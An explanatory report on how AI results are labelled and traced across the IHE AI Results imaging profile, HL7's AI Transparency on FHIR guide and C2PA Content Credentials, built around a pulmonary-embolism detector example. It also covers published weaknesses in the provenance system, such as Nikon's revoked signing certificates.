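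The display must in turn "make available for display" the identifier, version, name and manufacturer of the algorithm that produced each result, along with the result's date and time. That wording would allow a viewer to put the version number behind a menu. The requirement is stricter for the result itself, which the display must be able to show completely and unambiguously "without excessive user interaction".

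**Failure to display.** If a display can't present a result, the profile lets its maker choose whether it notifies the user, writes to a log or fails silently. Silent failure undermines one of IHE's reasons for wanting algorithms to send negative results, which is to let radiologists tell "nothing found" from "analysis not performed". If the display silently drops a positive result, the radiologist may assume that nobody ran the algorithm. The display must also make users aware that results are available, which would reduce the risk, but only if that notice includes the result it couldn't show.

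**Confidence.** The profile discusses confidence without requiring it, and calls it "an area of ongoing research". IHE suggests that a certainty score may suit findings that are present or absent, and a 95% interval may suit measurements. The profile's list of closed issues gives the answer "Don't know" to the question of how algorithms should encode confidence in each result.

The committee left the matter open because nobody had clearly defined confidence, certainty or probability, which physicians often asked for, and regulators might later insist on their own definitions. Some users also read too much into precise scores, and one workaround was to show only "certain" or "uncertain". IHE concluded that clinicians should first decide what they want to express.

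These are good reasons not to require a number, but a profile could still require a label saying whether the sender is supplying a raw score, a calibrated probability or no confidence value. This wouldn't require settling how to calculate the number. Currently, a display can't distinguish a model that produces no confidence estimate from one whose maker left the estimate out. Labels would also help with filtering. IHE expects that radiologists might set a confidence threshold below which their display hides a result. If one product's 80 is a calibrated probability and another's is a raw score, the same threshold will hide different kinds of result.

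In one partial exception, a sender can outline a region by giving each point in the image a probability of belonging to it, and displays must be able to show such regions. The clot detector could use this to mark the probable location of a clot. But the probabilities for individual points don't give the chance that the patient has a clot at all.

IHE considered whether a result should include its algorithm's approval status and approved use, and decided it should not. The committee recognized that this information could matter. For example, a display shouldn't initially show the radiologist results from an algorithm approved only as a "second reader". But it wasn't clear exactly what to encode, and IHE preferred to identify the algorithm in the result and have other systems supply its current approval status.

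This argument is strong for approval, because a regulator can withdraw approval after the result has been archived. It is weaker for the population the maker tested, which rarely changes for a given version. Looking up the scope also works only where somebody maintains the list. If the hospital sends its CT result to another hospital, the doctors there receive a version number but may have nowhere to look it up.

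### The chest CT case as a structured report

Under *AI Results*, the clot detector's output for the 16-year-old might look like this:

```
Header
  Manufacturer:            (the detector's maker)
  Model name:              (the detector's name)
  Software version:        3.2
  Device identifier:       (a unique number)
  Content date and time:   (when the analysis started)

Tree
  Procedure reported:      CT of the chest
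  Finding:                 (59282003, SCT, "Pulmonary embolism")
  Certainty of finding:    87%    <- the maker's own addition
```

Only one of the three facts missing from the original record has a required place, and only in part:

| Fact | Must the sender include it? | Must a display make it available? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: maker, name, version 3.2 and device identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Identity: the hospital's cut-off | No | No |
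| Confidence: 87% | No | Arguably, if the sender encodes it as a measurement |
| Scope: tested only on adults | No | No |

The identity fields would at least let staff find the results from version 3.2 if the maker withdrew it.

The example can include a certainty line because the profile's templates allow extra items and IHE lets makers include whatever details their model provides. The line's code comes from the mammography template, which expects a percentage. A sender that copied 0.87 without converting it to 87 would report a certainty of less than 1%. The template also defines the value as a likelihood, so the code would be wrong for a raw score.

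The doctor might not see the number. Displays must be able to show measurements, and IHE treats a numerical score on a continuous scale as a measurement. A maker that encoded the 87% as a measurement could therefore reasonably argue that conforming displays should show it. But the profile doesn't state this explicitly for confidence, so a buyer who cares about seeing the number should test whether the display shows it.

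For scope, a maker could add "tested on adults" to the tree as text, but the sorting program probably couldn't use it.

A program could overlook even a coded age limit if it were a separate item attached to the finding, and would then treat the result as an ordinary positive finding. IHE faced a similar problem with negative results. One existing method was to write "Finding: pulmonary embolism" and attach a second item, "Absent". A program that overlooked the second item would read a negative result as positive. IHE therefore requires simple negative findings to open with a different concept, so that the negation comes first.

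Revision 1.2 isn't entirely consistent about negative findings. One passage uses the concept "Clinical finding not suspected" and another uses "Clinical finding absent". If the detector gave a different patient a 3% chance of a clot, "not suspected" would be a reasonable summary, but "absent" would overstate the result.

If a radiologist rejected the finding on the 16-year-old's scan, the archive could store a new report that named the radiologist and referred to the original. *AI Results* allows this but does not define a workflow for accepting or rejecting results. IHE has since published a separate trial profile for that workflow, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025).

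*AI Results* doesn't cover sorting patients by urgency or sending results to the patient record, both of which were steps in the original story. IHE also chose not to discuss cases where unreviewed results about a stroke or pulmonary embolism go straight to the doctor who would treat it. It said this could be risky or against hospital policy, and it expected most hospitals to have an expert check results first. That expectation is reasonable, but the record in the CT case didn't show whether an expert had checked the finding.

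### A rejected confidence map and a proposed capability record

DICOM's working group on the base standard considered a proposal from the ophthalmology working group, called "Confidence Map for derived images", at a meeting that began in August 2023. The minutes (DICOM, 2023) list it as "Rejected", along with one other of the 33 new change proposals. The remaining 31 received numbers for further work.

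The minutes don't record why the committee rejected the proposed confidence field in 2023, so the rejection is poor evidence that the committee opposes such fields. The proposal may have had a technical flaw, or it may have duplicated an existing feature, since DICOM can already store a probability for each point of a region.

A more recent proposal concerns scope. Kämmerer and Schroeder (2026), in *AI Service Capabilities (AISCap)*, want each AI system to publish a record that other hospital software can search. They work for VISUS and Siemens Healthineers, which both sell imaging systems, and submitted the proposal to IHE on 30 June 2026. The record would contain:

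- the system's name, vendor and version
- the inputs it requires, defined by information in DICOM headers
- the type of output, such as a structured report or a screenshot
- a description of what the result contains
- the network addresses to use

The main purpose is to send the right scans to the right software without manual configuration. This would make part of scope machine-readable. For the clot detector, a program could check the scan type and body region first, so that unsuitable scans would be stopped before reaching the detector rather than caught from its results.

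The proposal doesn't list intended use or the tested population among the record's contents. DICOM headers have a field for the patient's age, so a maker could perhaps enter "18 or over" as a required input. But the software can process a 16-year-old's scan, so a maker who takes "required" literally would leave age out. The record would need a separate place for the conditions under which the maker tested the system. Kämmerer and Schroeder mention cards from the Radiological Society of North America that document models and datasets, but they describe these cards as meant for people to read.

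Makers could update or withdraw a record when their software changed, which fits IHE's view that a system's status belongs outside the result. The authors hadn't yet chosen a format for the record or decided how much version history to keep. The history matters because an old result needs the record for the software version that produced it.

### How widely vendors use structured results

Nobody seems to have published how many AI products send structured reports rather than screenshots or PDFs, or how many hospital viewers can display structured reports. The available numbers are small and come from testing events.

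In February 2026, IHE's radiology committee noted that 13 vendors had tested *AI Results* between 2022 and 2025. The figure doesn't separate AI makers from makers of archives and viewers, or show how many of the 13 went on to sell a conforming product. Nobody had tested result trees, which were added in 2022 to arrange a large set of findings so that a radiologist sees the main conclusion first.

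The committee had hoped to finalize the profile in 2025 but didn't. It also warned that differences in how vendors use the profile might require a breaking change. Vendors have some reason to wait until that risk has passed, but the committee needs more of them to try the profile to find out which parts cause trouble.

The tests take place at connectathons, events where vendors test their products while independent monitors observe. IHE Europe has a separate test for each kind of result, and a sender takes only the tests for the kinds it produces. Before the event, the sender writes a description of its algorithm, in any document format, to help the monitor understand the results. The instructions call for "a sentence or two" on what the algorithm does, such as detecting lung nodules, but don't require the sender to say which patients the maker tested it on. This step is not graded pass or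 fail.

To test displays, a human monitor works through the profile's requirements at the vendor's workstation. According to IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*, the sample reports include examples from the profile and files that vendors supplied at earlier events. This test is a better check than a vendor's own statement of conformance because someone other than the vendor looks at the screen. However, it covers only the version that the vendor brought, and the hospital may have installed a different one.

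Other events have been smaller. Kammerer (2025) reported that the AI track of a 2024 event in Trieste had 15 participants from nine organisations and eight systems, and ran for four days. The participants tried to fit AI into the reporting of chest and head scans, and found that they needed a standard way to pass on a radiologist's assessment of an AI finding. IHE's assessment profile followed in 2025.

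At least one AI product has produced a report in this format outside a connectathon. *Radiology AI in Practice*, from the health information technology society HIMSS, describes a demonstration in which Hyperfine's BrainInsight software marked a possible new brain lesion and used *AI Results* to encode its volume and a box around it. A router from another company, Qvera, then forwarded the report to the image archive and extracted the notes for a separate message to the patient record. The *AI Results* requirements cover the transfer to the archive but not the message to the patient record.

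One obstacle is a shortage of sample data. O'Donnell argued in *AIR Datasets and Root Results* that vendors find it harder to adopt the profile without a good set to develop and test against. Screenshots are an easy alternative, since almost any viewer can show them. IHE deliberately left them out of the profile because other software can't use a picture of a result to support decisions or fill in a patient record. A screenshot that shows "87%" and "version 3.2" may serve the radiologist quite well, but the sorting program would have to read the text out of the image.

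The American College of Radiology has had to accept this mixture of formats in Assess-AI, its registry for monitoring how AI tools perform in use. The first version of its *Assess AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) took effect on 1 July 2024. The College added a way to retrieve AI results as CSV files, which are plain tables of values, on 7 August, and support for structured reports based on *AI Results* on 12 September. The order suggests that the College couldn't count on hospitals having structured reports to send.

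The registry also collects radiologists' reports, but only final ones. If the AI results included a confidence for each finding, the College could compare those numbers with the radiologists' conclusions and estimate each product's calibration at each hospital. Radiologists who had seen the AI's answer might tend to agree with it, which would make the product look better than it was. Even so, the comparison would provide evidence from a hospital's own patients, which a maker's original tests often can't provide.

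## Encoding the fields in health records

The *AI Results* profile gets the clot detector's finding as far as the image archive, but the doctor on the next shift works from the patient record. Many record systems exchange data using FHIR.

### How FHIR stores a finding

FHIR divides a patient's record into resources, each describing one thing. A Patient resource holds a name and a date of birth, an Observation holds a measurement or finding, and a Device describes equipment or software. Resources refer to one another by identifier, so the Observation for the clot would point to the 16-year-old's Patient resource rather than repeat the date of birth.

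A resource's fields are called elements. Every resource can have a `meta` element, which holds data about the resource itself. If FHIR has no element for a fact, a sender can add an extension, which is an extra field with a published definition. Receivers may normally ignore extensions they don't recognize, except for a special kind that a later section covers.

Base FHIR can describe an AI system, its inputs and its output, but two vendors could do so quite differently. HL7 wrote *AI Transparency on FHIR* to give them a common method. The contributors include people from the agency that runs Medicare, the US standards institute NIST, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which publishes a model card format. The guide builds on FHIR Release 4, the version before the current one.

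### The compulsory label

In the guide's November 2026 build, every resource that AI has influenced must carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). The code goes in `meta.security`, an element that also holds confidentiality labels. HL7 justifies this location by arguing that security includes data integrity, which includes reliability and provenance.

The rule applies even if AI wrote only one element of the resource. A sender may also mark individual elements. In one HL7 example, a diagnostic report has marks on its conclusion and on the code for that conclusion, so a reader can tell which parts came from AI.

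HL7 defines AI broadly, as "any computer-based logic that touches health data" in a way that might affect confidence in the data. Its examples include software that summarizes notes or interprets images. Taken literally, the definition could also cover a simple risk calculator that hospitals have used for decades, so two hospitals might reasonably disagree about which results need the label.

The label doesn't show which model the sender used, how much of the work the AI did, or whether a clinician reviewed the output. A clot that a radiologist has confirmed and one that nobody has looked at would have the same code. The label also doesn't show whether the output is correct. One of the guide's examples is a blood test result that an AI converted from a PDF. According to HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026), an automatic check found that the result's code is for a mass concentration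 but its unit is a percentage.

A missing label is harder to interpret. HL7 calls the label the "always-present indicator" of AI involvement, but this is true only when the sender follows the guide. The guide relies on the sending system to declare its use of AI and doesn't cover how to detect undeclared use. If an unlabelled result arrives from an unfamiliar hospital, the receiver can't tell whether the hospital used no AI or hasn't adopted the guide.

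Receivers only have to be able to recognize the label. This requirement is weaker than the "display" and "handle" duties in HL7's obligation codes. The sorting program in the CT case could recognize the label, ignore it and still conform.

### From the finding to the model card

Everything beyond the label is optional:

| Record | What it holds | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| AIAST label on the resource | The fact that AI had some part in it | SHALL |
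| Marks on individual elements | Which parts AI produced or changed | MAY |
| Provenance | When the AI ran, who or what took part, and what the AI received as input | MAY |
| Device | The AI system's maker, name and version | MAY |
| DocumentReference | The model card or the prompt | MAY |

If a sender does create a Provenance record, the record SHALL follow the guide's profile.

A Provenance record links to the finding it describes, but the finding has no link to the record. To learn where the clot finding came from, a program has to search for Provenance records that have this Observation as their target. An empty result shows only that nobody recorded the details, and HL7 forbids receivers from concluding from it that AI was not involved.

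The Provenance record lists each participant as an agent. The AI system is one agent, described in a Device resource, and a person who checked the output is another. The record lists the inputs separately. For a language model, these could include the prompt, the patient's earlier results and a clinical guideline.

The Device resource can link to a model card if the system always uses the same one. Otherwise, the Provenance record can link to the card directly. The card is a file inside a DocumentReference, FHIR's resource for documents of any format.

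HL7 doesn't enforce a single model card format. The guide's HL7 change log sums up the position on which card to prefer as "indifferent". The guide gives examples of two formats:

- **Hugging Face**, a site for sharing AI models, uses a text document that opens with a block of machine-readable fields. The fields in HL7's example include language, licence and task ("image-segmentation"), but nothing about patients. Several of them, such as how the annotations were made, describe a dataset rather than a model.
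- **CHAI** uses XML, a structured text format, along with a PDF for people to read. CHAI (2026) lists purpose, version, performance and intended use among the contents.

The CHAI card is much closer to what the clot detector needs, but the sorting program could use the card's intended-use entry only if the maker wrote it as a condition the program could check. The guide allows any format, so a receiver can't rely on finding such an entry.

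### Where to put a probability

Base FHIR has a resource called RiskAssessment for recording probabilities. Its `prediction` element can hold an outcome, its probability as a single number or a range, and the period the prediction covers. The resource can also record the method and data behind the prediction. This would suit a tool that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next day. It suits the clot detector less well, because the detector reports what is on today's scan, and software would normally look for findings in Observations. RiskAssessment also uses percentages, so the sender would have to write 87 rather than 0.87.

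Other resources need an extension. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* (2025) includes a general one for the "certainty, confidence, or quality" of the item it is attached to. These are three different things, so a receiver couldn't tell from the extension alone that 87% was a calibrated probability.

Some projects have defined their own confidence fields. Medoco Health's draft *Orthovision AI FHIR Implementation Guide* (2026) has a score from 0.0 to 1.0. The open-source project LinuxForHealth has a field for a score, the method behind it and a plain-text explanation. The method entry could show whether a language model's score was calculated from token probabilities or generated as part of the model's output, but the method is optional. A receiving system that supports only one project's field will probably ignore the other's.

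HL7 has since added a confidence extension to the transparency guide. The January 2026 ballot version had extensions only for the model card and the kind of AI technology, according to HL7. Senders can attach the new extension anywhere in a resource, so it could replace many of the private fields. However, the guide doesn't require senders to include a confidence value. Receivers may also ignore a value that is included, because HL7 lists no must-understand extensions in the guide.

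### The chest CT case in FHIR

Here is how the clot detector's output could look if the sender used every optional part. The layout is simplified and leaves out the web addresses that identify each code system.

```
Observation "ct-finding"
  meta.security:  AIAST               <- required by the guide
  status:         final               <- required by base FHIR
  code:           Pulmonary embolism  <- required by base FHIR
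  value:          Present             <- the "yes" in the record
  subject:        Patient             <- leads to the date of birth
  AI confidence:  87%                 <- optional extension

Provenance "ct-origin"                <- optional record
  target:         "ct-finding"        <- the result it describes
  occurred:       date and time       <- when the detector ran
  reason:         AIAST               <- marks this as AI provenance
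  agent:          "detector-3-2"      <- the AI, as author
  entity:         the CT scan         <- what the AI received
  entity:         "detector-card"     <- the model card

Device "detector-3-2"                 <- optional record
  type:           Artificial-Intelligence
  manufacturer:   the maker
  deviceName:     the detector's name
  version:        3.2
  model card:     "detector-card"     <- optional extension

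DocumentReference "detector-card"     <- optional record
  type:           AImodelCard
  category:       AImodelCardCHAIformat
  version:        edition of the card
  data:           the card, including "tested on adults"
```

A sender could leave out the confidence extension and the last three resources and still conform. The difference to a receiver is large:

| Question | Label only | Full record |
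|---|---|---|
| Did AI have a part in this? | Yes | Yes |
| Which system and version? | Unknown | Version 3.2 |
| How likely is a clot? | Unknown | 87%, if the number is calibrated |
| Has a person checked the finding? | Unknown | No reviewer is listed |
| Did the maker test it on patients of this age? | Unknown | A person can find out from the card |
| What cut-off did the hospital use? | Unknown | Unknown |

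In FHIR, the status "final" means that the observation is complete. It doesn't show that a radiologist has signed off on the finding, because details of who signed it belong in Provenance. Even the full record can't rule out a radiologist's review, because a radiologist may have checked the scan without being added to the list of agents.

If the maker withdraws version 3.2 because it is faulty, the full record would let hospital staff trace the affected findings by searching for Provenance records that name this Device. HL7 includes a second, unrelated AI system in its examples to show that such a search doesn't return the other system's results. But HL7 warns that the label alone can't support this search because it doesn't identify the model. The search works only if the sender recorded Provenance or put a reference to the Device in the finding, and the guide requires neither.

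The search also depends on how the hospital records upgrades. If staff change the version in the existing Device resource from 3.2 to 3.3, an old Provenance record with an ordinary link to that resource will appear to refer to version 3.3. Creating a new Device resource for each version avoids this problem.

If a language model then writes a summary of the finding for the patient record, the summary needs its own label and Provenance, with the language model as an agent and the detector's Observation as an input. A program could then trace the summary back to the scan, much as it could in the mammography report. But when the guide's contributors discussed AI systems that work in sequence in August 2026, the guide had no explicit instructions for them, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). John Moehrke, a contributor and co-chair of HL7's security working group, agreed to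 add a note that such sequences were out of scope for this version.

### Why HL7 made the label compulsory

The January ballot offered labels and Provenance as methods implementers could choose according to their needs. HL7 marked the page containing this text "informative", meaning that it gave guidance rather than requirements.

The ballot also handled partly AI-written resources differently from the November build. It used a code at the top of the resource to indicate that elements further down were marked, and put AIAST on those elements. A program that looked only for AIAST at the top could have missed them. The November build requires AIAST at the top in every case, so checking for that one code is enough.

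Between these two versions, HL7 strongly recommended using both labels and Provenance but declined to enforce labels because they "may have adverse effects" in some use cases. It didn't identify the effects. One possible effect is that software that uses `meta.security` to control access hides a resource with a code it doesn't recognize.

By August, Moehrke had come to favour a compulsory label. He argued that without one, a receiver has to keep checking for Provenance on data that may have none. He reported that almost all the replies on HL7's discussion forum supported the requirement, and HL7 adopted it.

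The label takes up about 130 characters and is in the same place in every type of resource. Without it, a program opening a record with 200 results might have to run 200 extra searches. The label saves fewer searches on systems that support `_revinclude`, a FHIR search option that returns results together with their Provenance. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a member of the project, suggests this option as one way to avoid the extra searches. But because the label is inside the finding, it is still there when a sender exports the finding without its Provenance.

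A simple label is also enough for some purposes. HL7 wants developers to be able to exclude AI-generated data when training new models, and they could do this by leaving out every labelled resource. They would lose some useful data, such as long notes in which AI had changed one sentence, but might accept that.

The argument against the label is that it leaves out most of what the project set out to provide. The 2025 blog post described the goal as showing the level of AI influence, and distinguished three cases: an AI created the data, an AI suggested it and a person approved it, or an AI helped a person who was the main author. That December, *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) described a format that would let users see which data came from AI, "when, how, and by which algorithm". The compulsory part of the November build shows only whether AI was involved.

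HL7 included extra experimental codes in the ballot because AIAST doesn't show whether a clinician took part or reviewed the output. The change log lists the removal of experimental codes without a reason. HL7 had described them as a trial and planned to propose the useful ones for its main vocabulary, so some may return.

The loss matters in one of the guide's examples, in which an AI drafts an insurer's decision on whether to approve a treatment and a human reviewer at the insurer verifies it. The Provenance record names the reviewer. If the insurer sent only the label, the patient's doctor couldn't tell whether a person at the insurer had read the decision.

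A compulsory code for human review would add little to the size of a message and would help readers decide how much scrutiny a result needs. Defining "review" would be harder. A doctor who approves 50 AI suggestions in a minute has arguably reviewed them, but a code that counted this as review would falsely reassure readers.

If Provenance were compulsory everywhere, senders would have to protect or remove prompts containing patient data before sharing a record. In an earlier draft, HL7 described the most detailed records as "very verbose" and doubted that they would be justified after a model's initial period of use. Full Provenance seems excessive for software that corrects spelling in a letter, but reasonable for a clot detector whose results may need to be found again after a fault.

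Under the guide, a hospital's policy, another profile or a regulation can make Provenance compulsory for a particular use. Hospitals can't assume that regulators will do so. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the US government decided in October 2026 to stop requiring certified record software to give users similar details about predictive tools.

### Publication and early use

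HL7 had not published the first trial-use edition by 18 November 2026. The build from that day contained a request to publish version 1.0.0, but listed the current published version as "n/a". If a hospital names the guide in a purchase contract without specifying a version, a vendor could cite the January ballot, in which the label was optional.

Developers have tested the guide at HL7's connectathons. At the January 2026 event, participants worked through the draft and built a complete example. CHAI reported that participants wanted clearer requirements and more realistic use cases. The team planned another test in September.

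Some developers at a 2025 connectathon complained that Provenance was hard to work with because nothing in a result shows that a Provenance record exists. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* attributed this to a need for education. The compulsory label should help more than education would, since software can use it as a signal to search for the record.

At least one product uses the guide with real patients. Malte Sussdorff, a developer at the German company cognovis, told the August meeting that his implementation was running in two medical practices with about ten doctors. The software works in five steps:

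1. It converts speech to text.
2. It replaces details that identify the patient.
3. A language model turns the text into suggested FHIR resources.
4. A doctor approves the suggestions.
5. The software saves the approved resources with Provenance.

When several AI systems run in sequence, Sussdorff's team saves the text from the first step as a separate resource with its own Provenance. If a wrong drug name appears in the record, staff could check whether the error came from the speech software or the language model.

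Sussdorff said that connecting the guide to the product took about an hour with an AI coding agent, followed by a day of implementation. This is one developer's account of a small installation, and a large hospital with many older systems would probably need far longer. Still, the account suggests that Provenance is practical for a team that controls the software for both writing and displaying the data.

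At the time of the meeting, the product recorded the optional Provenance but not the AIAST label, so it would not have met the November requirement. Sussdorff opened a ticket during the meeting to add the label. In the planned design, an "AI assisted" marker appears beside a labeled value, and clicking it opens the Provenance.

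## Attaching signed provenance to images, video and documents

FHIR lets a hospital send a finding without its Provenance. A Content Credential usually travels inside the media file it describes.

### How a Content Credential works

In this invented example, an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street for a newspaper article. Under the C2PA specification, it attaches the record in four steps:

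1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One might record that an AI model created the picture, and when.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture and stores the hash as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and includes a certificate that identifies the signer.

C2PA (2026) calls the whole package a manifest, and its non-technical name is "Content Credential". If someone repaints part of the picture, the picture's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If someone edits the assertion about AI, it will no longer match the claim, and editing the claim would invalidate the signature.

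Suppose the newspaper's picture editor then crops the image. The editing program keeps the first manifest and adds a second one that refers to it:

```
Manifest 2 (newest), signed by the editing program
  opened:   parent is Manifest 1, with its hash
  edited:   cropped, source type "humanEdits"
  hash of the cropped picture

Manifest 1, signed by the image generator
  created:  15 March 2026, 14:30
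            software: the generator's name, version 3.5
            source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
  hash of the original picture
```

A recipient can check the cropped picture only against Manifest 2, because the original file is no longer there. The stored hash of Manifest 1 shows that nobody has altered that manifest, but the recipient has to trust that the editing program correctly recorded which original the picture came from.

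The newest manifest describes only a human edit, so software that read no further would miss the picture's AI origin. A news site that wants to label AI images therefore has to follow the chain back to the start. The manifest layout follows an example in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to the current version of the specification, 2.4.

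The chain may also have gaps. A later signer can't reword earlier assertions, but it can remove some of them if it declares the removal. A program may also shorten a long history. It can still keep the AI label by attaching a source type to the file it started from.

### What the standard requires about AI

If software attaches a Content Credential to newly generated AI content, C2PA requires the time of creation, the generating software and the digital source type. The source type is a code from a list maintained by IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Three of the codes signal generative AI:

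- `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model created the whole file.
- `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model enhanced, corrected or added to existing material.
- `compositeSynthetic` means that the file combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated.

The generating software may be separate from the model it uses. A design app could switch to another company's image model without changing its own name or version. Version 2.4 therefore adds an AI disclosure assertion, which can hold the model's name and an identifier such as a web address.

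The disclosure is optional, and its only required field is the model type. The schema that Google (2026) published for the assertion gives ONNX, a file format for models, and Flax, a programming library, as examples of model types. Many models share each of these, so the field would be almost no help in finding pictures from one faulty model. C2PA recommends filling in the other fields when the information is available. None of them is specifically for the model's version, but a maker could include it in the model's name, as one of C2PA's examples does.

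The disclosure can also describe human oversight as "fully autonomous", "prompt-guided" or "human-validated". "Human-validated" is similar to the human-review code that the FHIR transparency guide lacks, but here too the sender can leave it out.

The two publications on the new assertion differ on where to record the content's scientific discipline. C2PA's example puts it beside the group of fields that includes human oversight, while Google's schema puts it inside that group. Software built for one layout could miss the entry in a file that uses the other.

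C2PA recommends recording which part of a file AI changed, if the software can identify it. In one example, the record gives the position and size of a rectangle from which AI removed a tree. For video, the record can also give a time range, such as the 15 seconds in which AI replaced a speaker's face.

A sender can also include the prompt, reference images and settings such as the random seed. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises getting the writer's consent. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* cautions that products could override C2PA's privacy guidance.

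IPTC's own photo metadata identifies the model more directly. The 2025.1 edition of the photo standard has separate fields for the AI system used, its version, the prompt and its writer. IPTC has also added a prompt field to its video metadata. The table compares the photo fields with Content Credentials.

| Fact | Content Credentials 2.4 | IPTC photo metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI made the picture | Required for new AI content | Optional |
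| Generating software | Required for new AI content | Optional, as the AI system |
| Model type | Required within an AI disclosure | No field |
| Model name | Optional | Optional, as the AI system |
| Model version | No separate field | Optional |
| Prompt | Optional | Optional |
| Human oversight | Optional | No field |
| Confidence | No field | No field |
| Scope | No field | No field |

IPTC fields are ordinary metadata that anyone can edit without leaving a trace. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Metadata Assertion* lets a sender place these fields inside a signed manifest, so that later edits can be detected.

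### Confidence and scope in media files

A confidence field would add little to the flood picture, because there is no correct answer to compare the picture with. It would be more useful if AI software had sharpened a blurred number plate in a security video. The software might fill in a wrong digit, and a credential could show which area it changed but not how likely the digits were to be right. Stating the software's scope would also be useful if the maker had tested it only on daytime footage.

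The maker could add both facts as custom assertions. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* illustrates custom assertions with a set of camera details. As with private confidence fields in FHIR, another company's software would probably ignore both facts, since under C2PA software should handle unrecognized data rather than reject the manifest.

Signing a confidence value would still let the recipient detect whether someone had changed it, whereas HL7's "no-alter" code is only an instruction to intermediaries not to change it. The signature would not show whether a stated confidence of 87% was well calibrated.

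### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file it covers. It "does not certify the semantic truth of the assertions", as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) puts it. C2PA's guiding principles likewise limit the specification to whether provenance data is well formed, untampered and linked to the file, and exclude judgments about whether the data is good or bad.

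The signer is usually a product rather than a person. C2PA removed named people from its core assertions in version 2.0 and designed its list of trusted signers for hardware and software. A credential can therefore show that a certain model of camera signed a photo, but a newspaper would need other evidence of who took it. A manifest also separates assertions the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and a recipient could reasonably give the gathered ones less weight.

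If someone photographs an AI image on a screen, the camera's record that it took a photo is correct but can be misleading. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution tries to address this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 the service works only for still images.

The claim that the file is unchanged also has exceptions. The C2PA specification lets makers leave some metadata outside the hash, so that a photographer can later remove a location for privacy, even though C2PA tells the public that any modification will break the link between the file and its record. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

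The same researchers found they could replace a file's time stamp without detection. They reported that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They said people should not yet rely on the system for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

A genuine record can also fail the checks. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA's design avoids this if a trusted time stamp shows that the signer's certificate was valid when they signed, but the time stamp is optional.

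### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon introduced a signing service for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organizations and creators who needed a high level of trust. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault after the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could put a valid signature on an AI image.

Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would stop issuing certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It also decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. The revocation also affected honest photographers, presumably because Nikon couldn't tell from the signatures which pictures were fakes.

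Revocation works only if the recipient's software checks for it. Heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* noted that other checking sites kept accepting the fake images. Nikon revoked the certificate used to sign one of them in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested that image months later, Adobe's checking tool reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

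C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because an online query could reveal to the certificate's issuer what someone was looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that downloading a full list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids that method. Their argument seems strong, because someone who downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate they want to check.

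There seem to be no reports that Nikon has restarted the service. Other makers have had similar trouble. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI image that passed as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

### The trust list and the conformance programme

Anyone can create a key and sign a file, so software that checks signatures must decide which signers to trust. It traces the signer's certificate to the organization that issued it and checks whether that organization is on C2PA's trust list. The certificates are the same general type that secure websites use, because C2PA (2025) preferred established technology.

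The conformance programme covers products that create or check credentials and the organizations that issue certificates, called certificate authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, certified products that create credentials must use a certificate traceable to the trust list, and those that check credentials must consult the list. Irdeto (2026), a video security company, joined the list as a certificate authority in April 2026.

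C2PA froze its older, interim trust list on 1 January 2026, but certificates issued under it work until they expire, and content signed before then remains valid under the old rules. C2PA encourages software makers to show users which list a credential relies on, because the interim list did not require a certified product.

The programme rates how securely a product creates its credentials. Trust Over IP reported plans for four levels, but the highest defined by August 2026 was Level 2. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme still relied largely on applicants' own reports and did not examine how products worked or their source code. They also found no security requirements for products that check credentials, which may help explain why two certified tools disagreed about the Nikon image.

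It's hard to tell how far the programme has spread because there seems to be no published count of certified products, although the Content Authenticity Initiative points to a searchable version of the public list. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, but this is a count of organizations, not certified products.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode in which the phone signs the data from its image sensor, then Apple's servers develop the photo and add Apple's signature. Recipients therefore have to trust Apple rather than a signer on C2PA's list. If other phone makers did the same, newsrooms would have to keep track of several separate systems.

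### Finding a lost record

If stripping removes a manifest, C2PA offers two ways to find it again, which it calls soft bindings:

- An invisible *watermark* is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself. It can contain an identifier that leads to the manifest.
- A *fingerprint* is a set of features that software calculates from the content. Copies that look or sound nearly the same should have similar fingerprints.

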